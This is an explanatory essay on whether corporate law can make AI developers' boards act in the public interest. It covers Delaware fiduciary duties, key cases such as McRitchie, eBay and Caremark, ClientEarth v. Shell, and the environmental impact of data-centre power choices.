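# Corporate governance of AI developers in the public interest, and whether board duties reach environmental impact

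## How companies are governed and who bears the harms of AI development

Corporate governance is the rules and arrangements that determine who runs a company, for whose benefit, and who can hold those people to account. It matters for AI because companies build most of the leading systems. Their boards and executives decide when to release a model, how to respond when one causes harm, and where the electricity for a new data centre will come from. Many of the people affected own no part of the company and have no vote in it. Lawyers and policy researchers have therefore asked whether company law, or some arrangement inside the company, can make a board act in the public interest when doing so costs money. Most of their work concerns harm from the AI systems themselves. Far less concerns the power plants that supply those systems, or the systems' water use and emissions, although the same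 boards decide on both.

### The parts of a corporation

A corporation is a legal person separate from its owners, so it can hold property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. Its owners, called stockholders or shareholders, ordinarily lose no more than they paid for their shares if the company fails. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a board, rather than the shareholders, manages the company's affairs or directs the people who do. In practice, the board appoints officers, most importantly a chief executive, to run the company from day to day.

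Founders create a corporation by filing a charter (in Delaware, a "certificate of incorporation") with a state. By default, stockholders elect directors for one-year terms, as Delaware's specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, noted in *Roven v. Cotter* (1988), and holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove a director without giving a reason. The charter can change much of this. It can divide the board into classes with staggered terms, in which case stockholders normally need good cause to remove a director early. It can also give some shares extra votes. At Meta, the owner of Facebook, Mark Zuckerberg held 13.6% of the equity but a majority of the votes because insiders' shares carried ten votes each, according to the Court of Chancery's opinion in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024). A charter can also let one class of stock elect its own directors. Anthropic,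 the developer of the Claude models, uses this power to let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elect a majority of its board.

A company may incorporate in any American state, wherever it does business, and that state's law then governs dealings between its directors and stockholders. Most large companies choose Delaware. The Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report* lists more than 2.28 million entities there, including over two-thirds of the Fortune 500. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and so is OpenAI Group, the company behind ChatGPT. Outside the state, however, Delaware law governs only their internal affairs. Pollution, dangerous products and working conditions fall mainly under the ordinary law of the places where a company operates.

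A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act for another's benefit. Directors owe theirs to the corporation and its stockholders. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, a guide for non-lawyers, divides the duty into loyalty, which means putting the company ahead of one's own interests, and care, which means informing oneself properly before deciding. Directors breach the duty of care only through gross negligence, and even then a company's charter may excuse them from paying damages. Under a presumption called the business judgment rule, courts also defer to informed, disinterested, good-faith decisions, even when they turn out badly. The duty of loyalty is stricter, and it forbids directors to have the company break the law for profit. It also requires them to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's compliance with the law, including environmental law. This monitoring obligation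 is called the duty of oversight, or the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case.

When directors breach these duties, the loss usually falls on the company, and a board is unlikely to have the company sue its own members. A stockholder can instead bring a derivative suit in the company's name, with any damages going to the company. People who own no shares, such as a family living downwind of a data centre's turbines or a person harmed by a chatbot, cannot bring such a suit. They must sue the company for negligence, product liability or nuisance, or persuade a regulator to act. Petrin (2026), in *Corporate Accountability for AI*, points out that when AI harms third parties and the company becomes liable, claims against its directors and officers may follow. In those claims, however, the outsider's injury matters only to the extent that it caused the company a loss.

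### Externalities and the purpose of the company

An externality is a cost of a company's activity that falls on people outside it and is missing from its accounts. Laster uses the standard example, a factory that can choose between a cheap manufacturing process that pollutes more and a dearer one that pollutes less. Suppose the cheap process saves $10 million a year and does $30 million of damage, spread across a town. The owners keep the whole saving and feel only their own small share of the damage, so the dirty process pays, although everyone taken together is $20 million worse off. A government can forbid the process, tax it by the amount of the damage, or subsidise the cleaner one. (Externalities can also be benefits, as when published research helps people who never paid for it.)

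Strine (2025), a former Chief Justice of Delaware, argues in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* that stockholders can profit from harm their companies never make good. He cites tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded petrol. Because companies pay out profits year by year, stockholders often recover their whole investment and more from such businesses. Nobody, he adds, expects the stockholders of the big energy producers to hand back their gains to pay for climate change. He therefore calls it nonsense to say that stockholders have every reason to avoid such harm because they are "residual claimants", who profit only after the company has met everyone else's legitimate claims. He expects the same pattern in AI unless the law prevents it, since the race to be first is intense and large investment funds press managers for quick returns. The history doesn't prove that AI will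 follow this pattern, but it does show that limited liability and the wish for profit can't be relied on to solve the problem on their own.

The underlying dispute is about what a company is for. Shareholder primacy is the view that directors should run a company for the financial benefit of its stockholders and consider other people only so far as that helps. Its critics hold that a company has obligations to its "stakeholders", meaning workers, customers, neighbours and others whom its conduct affects, whether or not stockholders benefit. Laster's opinion, published by the Delaware Courts, traces the dispute to a 1919 Michigan case against the Ford Motor Company, in which the court held that a business corporation exists primarily for its stockholders' profit. In 1931 the law professor Adolf Berle argued that managers hold all their powers for the benefit of the shareholders. Merrick Dodd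 replied a year later that public opinion was coming to see the company as having "a social service as well as a profit-making function". Dodd was describing where he thought the law might go, and he conceded that it had not yet got there. Berle said in 1954 that Dodd had won the argument, but Laster reads him as meaning that managers' attitudes had changed while the law had not.

The best recent defence of stockholder primacy comes from a sitting judge of the same court. In *Back to Basics*, Will (2026) argues that a duty is enforceable only if it has a focus. If a board could excuse knowingly hurting stockholders by citing a benefit to the environment, and excuse hurting employees by citing a benefit to customers, no court could hold it to any duty. Will therefore treats other interests as "a means, but not an end". On this view, environmental, labour and consumer laws set limits, and directors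 pursue stockholder value within them.

As a point about enforcement, this is hard to answer, but it counts against a duty owed to everybody that no particular person is entitled to enforce. Most of it would not apply to a narrow duty with a named enforcer. The argument also depends heavily on those outside laws being adequate, and Strine doubts that they will be. Like the other judge, he held that stockholder welfare was the directors' sole end under Delaware law, and he wants to rely mainly on outside regulation. But American companies, including technology companies, are free to spend on politics, and much of that spending goes to loosening the rules that are supposed to contain them. For AI, he would begin with strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its system causes whether or not anyone can show carelessness. So the two judges disagree less about directors' duties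 than about whether legislatures can be relied on.

The plaintiff in *McRitchie* made a more ingenious argument, which accepted that directors serve stockholders. Most of Meta's public shares belong to institutions that own a slice of the whole market. The plaintiff argued that harm by Meta to the wider economy costs those investors money elsewhere in their portfolios, so directors who served them properly would have to avoid causing it. Laster dismissed the suit, holding that directors owe their duties to people as investors in that company, not as owners of other companies. Drawing on the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, he also identified a flaw in the theory, which is that an owner of every firm in an industry would also gain if the firms all cut output and raised prices. In addition, an illness or a ruined view doesn't reduce the value of a portfolio unless some company's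 profits fall as a result.

### Who can influence an AI company

People other than directors and stockholders can also influence a company. Cihon, Schuett and Baum (2021) identified nine types of actor, three inside the company and six outside, in *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, which they believed was the first survey of how companies govern AI.

| Actor | Main ways to influence the company |
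|---|---|
| Managers | Set policies, review processes and oversight bodies; shape the company's culture |
| Workers | Design the systems; raise concerns, sign open letters, leak, walk out |
| Investors | Question managers, vote on resolutions, replace directors, sell, sue |
| Corporate partners and competitors | Set contract terms or insurance conditions; compete on reputation |
| Industry consortia | Agree on good practice and turn it into standards |
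| Nonprofit organisations | Research, campaign, build coalitions |
| The public | Choose products, vote, protest |
| The media | Investigate and publicise |
| Governments | Regulate, tax, subsidise, buy, inform |

According to the paper, the actors achieve the most in combination. For instance, Google withdrew from a Pentagon project to classify drone video in 2018 after a leak, press coverage and a staff petition.

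Cihon, Schuett and Baum take almost no position on what the public interest is. They write that it may be defined by costs and benefits, by what voters prefer or by rights and duties, and they rule out only the view that a company's sole aim should be shareholder profit. That is a reasonable way to begin a survey, but it gives a board little guidance. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, do not expect an agreed definition. What matters to them is who decides and whether the people affected can organise, get independent information and challenge the decision. By that measure, a company gives up little power when it consults the public on questions it has chosen and keeps the right to ignore the answers.

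The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021), a summary from Baum's own institute, states that the survey does not try to evaluate how effective each option is. It also corrects the survey's claim that academics publish less AI research than companies, when they publish substantially more. Oddly for a survey of corporate governance, the board of directors is not one of the nine actors and appears mainly as something that investors can try to replace.

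The paper says little about the environment. It notes in one sentence that competition to build more powerful systems can increase energy use and so global warming, which it classes as an externality. It also mentions that about 6,000 Amazon employees signed a letter in 2018 asking the company to stop supplying AI for oil extraction, and that management carried on. The only other reference is a passing comparison with fossil-fuel lobbying. The coverage is thin partly because the paper predates the building boom that followed ChatGPT, and partly because it focuses on those who can influence a company. It considers people who can only feel the effects, such as future generations, only as part of the general public interest, and many of the people climate change will harm are in this group.

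### Rules that leave the decision open

Gadinis (2026), in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, argues that company law already regulates AI because the most important decisions (what to train, how long to test, whom to give access) are made inside companies. He describes three mechanisms. A company's legal form determines who makes decisions and gives them discretion. The duty of oversight requires directors to pay attention to the gravest risks of the business, but does not dictate what they conclude. Securities law requires listed companies to be candid with investors, but does not regulate the substance of their conduct. Even these disclosures can be minimal. By his account, Meta's whole AI risk factor for 2025 is a single sentence warning that its AI initiatives may not succeed. Gadinis concludes that a company can satisfy all three and know its legal limits, but still have no guidance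 on what to do within them.

Gadinis argues that the direction comes from rules that companies write for themselves, which he calls "corporate ordering". Microsoft has an office that reviews sensitive uses of its AI and has handled more than 900 submissions. Anthropic and OpenAI publish codes of conduct for their models. Gadinis also claims that public law then copies these private rules, and that the European Union's AI Act largely reproduces Microsoft's internal structure. The resemblance may be real, but it doesn't prove that the Act was modeled on Microsoft. Cihon, Schuett and Baum noted that the European Commission's proposal followed the Commission's own policy paper and the guidelines of an expert group.

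Private rules can also fail when the same company writes and applies them, and Gadinis himself gives an example. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged an account for planning gun violence, and a safety team urged the company to tell the authorities. Leadership closed the account but did not alert the authorities, because the case did not meet the company's threshold of a "credible and imminent" threat. The user carried out the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026.

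Gadinis's examples all concern the behaviour of AI products or what companies tell investors about them, but his three mechanisms are general and also apply to a board's choice of power supply. The private codes are harder to extend, because a chatbot's constitution does not govern how its maker generates electricity. A company would need separate commitments on energy to fill the same gap.

### The environmental scale and two test decisions

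The International Energy Agency's 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world total, and projected about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. AI accounts for only part of that use but drives much of the growth. The agency expected gas and coal together to meet over 40% of the additional demand to 2030. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centres used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023 and directly used about 66 billion litres of water, mostly for cooling. Generating their electricity took much more water. These estimates predate the construction of 2026. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours. If gas turbines supply all of it, at roughly 0.4 to 0.55 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour depending on the design, they emit about 3.5 to 5 million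 tonnes a year.

Two decisions will serve to test each mechanism of governance against the same facts.

**(a) The safety warning.** A board learns that the company's own safety staff, or an outside evaluator, have found a serious danger in a model, and it must decide whether to continue with training or release. Pausing would lose revenue and perhaps the lead over a competitor, while continuing would put users and other people at risk. The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit filed in August 2025 over a chatbot's alleged psychological harm, describe a similar situation. According to Gadinis's summary of the complaint, they allege that OpenAI overrode its safety team's request for more time to probe the model for faults so that it could launch before a rival. Their allegation concerns the company's management, whereas in this test the warning reaches the board.

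**(b) The gas turbines.** A board must choose how to power a new one-gigawatt data centre. On-site gas turbines could be running soon. An alternative, such as a grid connection backed by new wind, solar and storage, would be cleaner but would take longer or cost more. The turbines emit carbon dioxide, which causes harm worldwide, and nitrogen oxides, which mainly harm people nearby. If the company owns the turbines, their emissions count as its direct (Scope 1) emissions.

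The turbine decision is almost exactly like Laster's factory. The board can estimate the harm in advance, and nearly all of it falls on outsiders. With a valid permit the harm is also lawful, so the rule that directors may not break the law for profit does not settle the matter. The safety warning is harder to judge because staff may disagree about how likely the danger is, and the worst outcomes may have no precedent from which to estimate them. But a disaster could also ruin the company through lawsuits, lost customers or a government ban, so even a board that cares only for its stockholders has a much stronger reason to act on the warning than to limit the harm from the turbines.

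## Whether directors may put the public or the environment before profit

Ordinary Delaware law gives directors wide freedom to help outsiders and almost no obligation to do so beyond obeying the law. These rules affect whether stockholders can sue a board for giving up profit to act on a safety warning or pay more for cleaner power, and whether a court will help anyone trying to push a reluctant board to do the same. They govern conventional companies such as Meta and Alphabet. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, was a public benefit corporation (PBC) for only about a year before returning to the conventional form in 2024, according to Gadinis's *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*. Anthropic and OpenAI are PBCs, whose directors must balance profit against other interests, but the rules on careless, conflicted and unlawful decisions apply to them too.

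### How a court reviews a board's decision

In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Laster separates the standard of conduct, which is how directors are expected to act, from the standard of review, which is the test a court applies when somebody sues. The standard of review is usually much easier to meet, so directors can fall short of the standard of conduct and still win.

A stockholder who brings a derivative suit must first ask the board to sue, or plead specific facts suggesting that at least half the directors could not consider the request impartially, and many suits end at this stage. The stockholder must then overcome the business judgment rule. They can do this by showing that the directors were grossly negligent in informing themselves, that most of them had a personal interest in the decision or were beholden to somebody who did, or that they acted in bad faith. Otherwise the court asks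 only whether the directors could rationally have thought that the decision would benefit stockholders.

The duty of care therefore concerns how directors reach a decision much more than what they decide. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union agreed to sell the company after a two-hour meeting and a twenty-minute oral presentation, without reading the merger agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they were grossly negligent, even though the sale price was well above the market price. The ruling alarmed directors, and a year later the state legislature allowed companies to add a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. Most large companies now have this exculpation clause, but a court can still block a careless decision before it takes effect. Since 2022 a charter can also protect senior officers, but not against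 derivative suits, so executives who carelessly override a safety team have less protection than directors who fail to stop them through similar carelessness.

No charter can excuse a director from damages for disloyalty. The obvious case is a conflict of interest, such as a director who owns part of the firm selling the company its turbines. If conflicts like this taint the board's decision, the court may apply its strictest test, "entire fairness", under which the defendants must prove that the price and the process were fair. Directors are also disloyal if they act in bad faith, even when they gain nothing personally. In an October 2026 post on CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page, law professor Robert Rhee distinguishes four forms of bad faith: intentional misconduct, knowing violation of the law, failure of oversight, and waste of the company's assets.

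Recent cases have left this framework in place. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of good faith* page lists a November 2026 ruling in which the Court of Chancery held that the business judgment rule protected directors who fired a chief executive. It also lists the Delaware Supreme Court's decision that month to hear an appeal about good faith at Cloudflare, an internet-infrastructure company whose two founders controlled just over half the votes. That appeal could change what stockholders must prove, but it arises from a dispute over the company's share structure, not harm to outsiders.

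### Why profit does not excuse breaking the law

Suppose a company can earn $100 million by running turbines without a permit, and the expected fine is $10 million. Some law-and-economics scholars would treat the fine as a price. Daniel Fischel argued in 1982 that a firm may do well to break a law and pay the penalty, much as a person might break a contract and pay damages. He and Frank Easterbrook also argued that managers have no general duty to obey regulatory laws when violations are profitable.

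Delaware law bars directors from knowingly breaking the law, however profitable that would be. The leading statement of this ban comes from a 2011 case about Massey Energy, a coal company whose stockholders accused its managers of wilfully disregarding mine-safety rules. Strine, then a judge of the Court of Chancery, wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". Neither the business judgment rule nor an exculpation clause protects directors who knowingly defy the ban. Laster values it because it reinforces laws from outside company law. If a legislature forbids a kind of pollution, for example, directors may not choose to pollute and pay the fine.

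The rule has two limits that matter for AI companies. It applies only when there is a law to break, and for much of what AI developers do there is none. It also applies only when directors know they are breaking the law. If the law is unclear and a board honestly relies on competent legal advice that its turbines need no permit, the directors are not disloyal even if a later ruling finds that the turbines did need one. The company would still face whatever penalty the environmental statute imposes.

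### What directors may do for outsiders

Directors are usually legally safe when they make a lawful decision that helps outsiders. In *Unocal* (1985), a hostile takeover case, the Delaware Supreme Court accepted that a board could consider a bid's effect on creditors, customers, employees and perhaps "the community generally". But it held that directors must act in the best interests of the corporation's stockholders. Laster reconciles the two by treating outsiders' interests as a means to long-term value. He writes that a company that consistently harms the wider economy may become a pariah, so directors can and should take such harm into account.

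*Nemec v. Shrader* (2010), one of the cases Laster discusses, shows how much discretion directors have. A company was about to sell a business for roughly $700 a share. Before the sale closed, it used a contractual right to buy out retired executives at $162.46 a share, which left about $60 million more for the other shareholders. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors owed the retirees no fiduciary duty over the buyout, because the right to redeem their shares came from a contract. But Laster notes that the directors could have let the retirees keep their shares if they believed that current employees would work harder and stay longer after seeing the company treat its retirees well. The business judgment rule would have protected either choice.

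The clearest limit comes from *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a case about craigslist, the classified-advertising website. eBay had bought 28.4% of craigslist in 2004, and its two other stockholders, Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, controlled the board. They ran the site largely as a public service and made little effort to earn money from it. They feared that after their deaths eBay would buy shares from their heirs and change that. In 2008 they adopted three measures against eBay, and the Court of Chancery applied a different test to each:

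| Measure | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered terms for directors, which stopped eBay from electing one on its own | Business judgment rule | Upheld |
| A "poison pill", which would dilute a stockholder that bought more shares | Enhanced scrutiny: was it a reasonable response to a real threat? | Rescinded |
| New shares for stockholders who gave craigslist first refusal on their holdings | Entire fairness, because the two men stood on both sides | Rescinded |

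Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* reports the outcome of a dispute over craigslist's poison pill. Voss (2010) notes in *The eBay Decision* that no Delaware court had examined a poison pill at a private company before. The two directors who adopted the pill defended it as a way to protect craigslist's culture. The court replied in its opinion, published by the Delaware Courts, that pursuing interests other than stockholders' "must lead at some point to value for stockholders". It also said it would not question rational judgments about how charitable gifts, higher wages or a particular corporate culture might create that value.

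The craigslist directors lost because they used a defensive device against a fellow stockholder and could not connect it to stockholder value. The court did not order the company to charge for more advertisements. The directors would probably have won if they had been making an ordinary business decision and had said that a free and trusted site would be worth more in the long run.

Jeffrey Gordon, a law professor, reads the permission more broadly. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), he argues that directors need not maximise profit when doing so would create externalities that they want to avoid. His reading is hard to reconcile with the language of *eBay* if it covers sacrifices that the directors admit will never benefit stockholders. The difference seldom matters in practice, because a board with competent lawyers can nearly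 always cite a long-term benefit. A board that prefers the harmful option can do this just as easily, so the permission is almost useless as a constraint.

### When the company is for sale

Directors lose most of this freedom once they decide to sell the company for cash. After the sale, its stockholders will have no stake in its future, so they can't benefit later from its good treatment of employees or creditors. The rule comes from *Revlon* (1986). Revlon, a cosmetics company, was fighting a takeover by Pantry Pride and had given its stockholders notes (a form of debt) in exchange for some of their shares. The notes later fell in value. Pantry Pride bid $56.25 a share and announced that it would top any offer from a rival bidder, Forstmann Little. But the board agreed to sell to Forstmann at $57.25 on terms that discouraged further bids, partly because Forstmann had promised to support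 the price of the notes.

The Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had been disloyal. Their task during an auction was to get the best price for stockholders, and protecting the noteholders did not help them do that. The same rule would prevent the board of a conventional AI developer, when selling the company for cash, from accepting a lower bid because the bidder had a better safety record. The board could still prefer that bidder if regulators seemed likely to block the higher bid, since stockholders get nothing from a sale that never closes.

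Gadinis gave a more recent example, Musk's 2022 takeover of Twitter, in the Associated Press report *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (ABC News, 2026). He argued that Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate.

This slightly overstates the rule, because a bid does not by itself oblige a board to sell. In *Airgas* (2011), the Court of Chancery let directors refuse an offer well above the market price because they believed, after a proper investigation, that the company was worth more in the long term. Twitter's directors could have refused Musk's offer if they honestly believed the same about Twitter, but their advisers' figures would have made that difficult. They could not have refused solely because of what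 they thought he would do to public debate, unless that also affected what stockholders would receive.

### *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* and the investor who owns everything

James McRitchie, a long-standing campaigner for shareholder rights, sued to turn directors' permission to avoid externalities into a duty. The Shareholder Commons, a nonprofit that wants investors to protect the economy as a whole, supported his suit, according to *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024). McRitchie argued that "the stockholders" to whom directors owe duties are diversified investors, chiefly the institutions that owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares in June 2023, and that Meta had profited at the expense of their other holdings. His evidence included press reports that Meta's own research had found Instagram worsened body-image problems for one in three teenage girls, and that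 Meta had not acted because young users were vital to its revenue. He also pointed out that Meta cited $5 billion of safety spending but had spent $44 billion buying back its own shares in 2021.

He then argued that the directors had a conflict of interest, because Meta required each outside director to hold at least $750,000 of its stock. The directors would gain when Meta beat the market, even if the market as a whole did worse. If that counted as a conflict, the business judgment rule would not apply, and the directors would have to prove that Meta's whole business model was fair to diversified investors. McRitchie suggested that courts could begin with companies large enough to affect the entire economy.

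Laster dismissed the case even though he accepted the factual allegations for the purpose of the motion. No Delaware court had explicitly said that directors owe duties to stockholders only as investors in that one company, so he inferred the rule from what earlier courts had done. All of Revlon's original noteholders had been its stockholders weeks before, and many probably still were, yet the directors could not favour them as noteholders. When courts review a merger, they ask whether the seller's stockholders got a fair price, and never whether those stockholders also own the buyer, although for diversified investors the premium mostly moves money between their own holdings. As for the alleged conflict, Delaware courts have long thought that owning stock gives directors a reason to serve stockholders well.

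Meta's exculpation clause would not have saved the directors. If they owed duties to diversified investors, they had deliberately pursued the wrong goal, which could be bad faith. The whole case therefore turned on who "the stockholders" were, and Laster held that Delaware Supreme Court precedent would have bound him even if he had found the policy argument convincing. (He did not.)

A company can still adopt McRitchie's rule voluntarily. Laster describes three kinds of charter provision that could do this, with sample wording for each. The first would limit the company to businesses that do not profit at the expense of the wider economy, and a stockholder could ask a court to void anything outside that limit. The second would restrict the powers of the company and its directors to promoting the welfare of diversified investors. The third would redirect the directors' duties. Courts have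 not yet tested such clauses for this purpose. Under the first two, judges would have to decide what benefits a diversified investor.

At an existing company, the board would ordinarily have to propose such an amendment and the stockholders would have to approve it. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so the institutions McRitchie wanted to protect can't make the change without him. A founder could write one of these clauses into a new company's charter, but the PBC is already a simpler option for founders who want a public purpose.

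Gordon agrees with the result but thinks that Laster overstated the principle. He argues that boards often adopt governance practices that diversified investors favour across all companies, even when the directors believe that other practices would suit their own company better. Courts also let controlling stockholders consider their other interests. In *Sinclair Oil v. Levien* (1971), a parent company made its subsidiary pay out virtually all its profits as dividends, partly to fund investments elsewhere. The Delaware Supreme Court applied the business judgment rule because every stockholder received an equal amount per share. Gordon concludes that a board may consider diversified investors' wish to limit climate change, provided that stockholders can vote out directors who go too far. This argument supports a board that already wants to cut emissions, but it gives investors no way to compel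 an unwilling board to do so.

### *ClientEarth v. Shell* and a duty to consider the environment

English law appears more promising because it mentions the environment. Under section 172 of the Companies Act 2006, directors must act in the way they consider, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members (shareholders). In doing so, they must "have regard" to several matters, including the impact of the company's operations on the community and the environment. Section 174 adds a duty of reasonable care, skill and diligence.

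ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, relied on both sections when it sued Shell's directors in February 2023 (Taylor Wessing, 2023). It held 27 Shell shares. According to CMS's *ClientEarth's derivative claim against directors for alleged breaches of duties*, it also alleged that the directors had failed to comply with a 2021 Dutch court order that Shell cut its emissions by 45% by 2030. A Dutch appeal court set that target aside in November 2024. ClientEarth argued that Shell's plans were inadequate for the company itself because they left it exposed to the risks of climate change and the move away from fossil fuels. This argument was more modest than McRitchie's, since it did not ask the directors to sacrifice Shell's interests for the climate.

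An English shareholder needs the court's permission to continue a derivative claim, and must first show a prima facie case, meaning evidence that would justify permission if it went unanswered. The High Court ruled in May 2023 that ClientEarth had not shown one, as Mondaq's *Permission refused for climate change activist shareholder to bring derivative action* explains. Mr Justice Trower reached the same conclusion in July after a hearing, and the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal in November.

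The claim failed mainly because the court deferred to the directors. ClientEarth wanted the court to recognise more specific duties, such as how much weight directors should give to climate risk, but the judge would not add to the general duties in the Act. Cleary Gottlieb's *High Court Dismisses ClientEarth Claim Against Shell Board of Directors* notes that he was reluctant to examine whether the board had properly considered other people's interests. Section 172 requires directors to consider the environment while pursuing the company's success, but lets them decide how much weight to give it. To succeed, ClientEarth would in effect have had to show that no reasonable board could have chosen Shell's strategy.

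The judge also held that the declaration ClientEarth wanted, that the directors had breached their duties, would have had no practical legal effect. According to the summary in Climate Change Laws of the World's *ClientEarth v Board of Directors of Shell*, the judge said shareholders who wanted to express a view of the directors' conduct should vote at a general meeting. The size of ClientEarth's holding and its evident interest in climate policy also counted against it. Mishcon de Reya's *Heavy duties* (2023) concludes that the ruling casts doubt on whether activists with environmental or social aims can use derivative claims outside exceptional cases.

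That last point is the most discouraging for outsiders, because shareholders who think mainly about money have little reason to bring such a claim, and those who care enough about the environment to bring one invite suspicion about their motives. This is only one decision at a preliminary stage, and a claim with stronger evidence of harm to the company might succeed. But the case suggests that adding the environment to the list of things directors must consider has little effect unless someone can make them give it a minimum weight.

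### Applying the rules to the two decisions

If a board delays a model because of a safety warning, it can point to what a serious accident would cost the company, and a Delaware court is unlikely to second-guess it. The board is also protected if it releases the model after reading the warning, questioning the people who wrote it and honestly concluding that the risk is worth taking, provided it has no disqualifying conflict. Under *McRitchie*, large shareholdings would not count as a conflict, even if the directors stood to make a fortune from the release. A board that barely glances at the warning may breach the duty of care, but an exculpation clause would normally spare the directors from paying damages. The position changes if the board knows that the law forbids the release, or if it consciously ignores a danger it has a duty to monitor, which falls under the duty of oversight.

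For the data centre, the board may choose the cleaner supply even if it costs more or arrives later. It could cite volatile gas prices, local opposition, customers' climate targets, or the chance that stricter rules will make the turbines expensive to keep. It should record those reasons, because minutes stating that the extra cost would never benefit stockholders would invite a challenge based on *eBay*. The board may also choose the turbines because earlier capacity means earlier revenue. A stockholder who complains of harm to the climate or to their other investments will lose under *McRitchie*, and one who complains that the turbines are a bad investment must overcome the business judgment rule.

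If the turbines needed a permit and the directors knowingly ran them without one, a stockholder could sue the directors for disloyalty, and neither the profits nor the company's charter would protect them. A stricter limit on turbine emissions would therefore constrain the board in a way its general duties do not.

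## The duty to oversee: what boards must monitor

Directors who knowingly cause the company to break the law breach their duty of loyalty, but they could avoid most such knowledge by never asking questions. The duty of oversight partly closes that gap by requiring directors to try in good faith to learn of serious problems and to act on warnings. At an AI developer, this duty affects whether a safety team's warning reaches the board and what directors must do after reading it.

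### Two ways to breach the duty

Caremark International, a health-care company, pleaded guilty to fraud in 1995 over payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. Stockholders sued the directors for failing to notice. In 1996, Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement under which the directors paid nothing, because he thought the claim was weak. He called its legal theory "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. But he also wrote that a board must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate reporting system, and later courts built on that duty.

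The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the idea in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and described two ways to breach the duty. Directors can fail completely to set up any system of reporting or controls. Or they can set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring the warnings ("red flags") it produces. AmSouth, the bank in that case, had paid $50 million in penalties because employees did not report suspicious transactions. Its directors still won, since the bank had a reasonable system and they had no warning that it was failing.

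Either way, the stockholder must show bad faith. Zurn (2026) explains in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* that directors must know they are not doing their job. Even gross negligence, which Delaware courts treat as close to recklessness, is not enough. One reason is that *Stone* placed oversight under the duty of loyalty, which exculpation clauses do not cover, as Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) notes. If carelessness counted as a breach, plaintiffs could relabel any careless decision as an oversight failure, and the clauses would protect nobody. Courts also worry about hindsight, because after almost any disaster somebody can find an earlier report that mentioned the hazard.

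### Mission-critical risks

Courts dismissed most oversight claims until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its managers handled food safety and dealt with the inspectors, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular time for discussing the subject. The board's minutes contained no sign that managers had told it about a series of bad test results. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed. Meson, a corporate lawyer who has applied these cases to AI, concludes that when a risk is "mission-critical", a board cannot rely only on what managers choose to report. The term clearly covered food safety at a company that made only ice cream, but it is vaguer for other businesses, and Harvard University's *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* points out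 that Delaware courts have given no clear test for it.

The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. The board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, received no regular reports on it, and did not treat the first crash as a warning. After the court let the claim proceed, the parties settled for $237.5 million. Boeing also agreed to create a board committee on aerospace safety, to keep at least three directors with relevant expertise, and to separate the jobs of chief executive and chair. Insurers paid the settlement, so the board changes were probably the more important result.

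In *McDonald's* (2023), Laster held that officers also owe the duty to oversee, within their own areas. Stockholders had sued the company's head of human resources, accusing him of ignoring sexual harassment and committing it himself. Laster later dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the problem. Akin describes a similar case from early 2026, in which the court held that ignoring clear signs of sexual misconduct can support claims against both directors and senior officers. By the same logic, an AI developer's head of safety who learns of a serious legal violation must address it or report it upward.

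Very few oversight claims reach trial. The first to do so, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026), concerned Facebook, now Meta, whose privacy failures led to a $5 billion federal fine in 2019. Stockholders alleged that the directors had let the company keep violating an earlier federal order to protect users' data. In 2023, Laster refused to dismiss the case and said directors had either gone along with the improper behaviour or ignored it, as Carrier Management (2023) reported. The trial opened on July 16, 2025 and ended the next day in a settlement, before Zuckerberg testified.

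The stockholders had sought $8 billion. They accepted $190 million for the company, along with new policies on directors' conduct, insider trading and whistleblowers, according to KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case*. The payment is less than 4% of the fine, and Bloomberg Law reports that insurers will contribute. Because of the settlement, no judge ruled on whether the directors had breached their duty. DLA Piper (2025) observes that this left the limits of oversight liability unresolved.

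### The second Boeing suit

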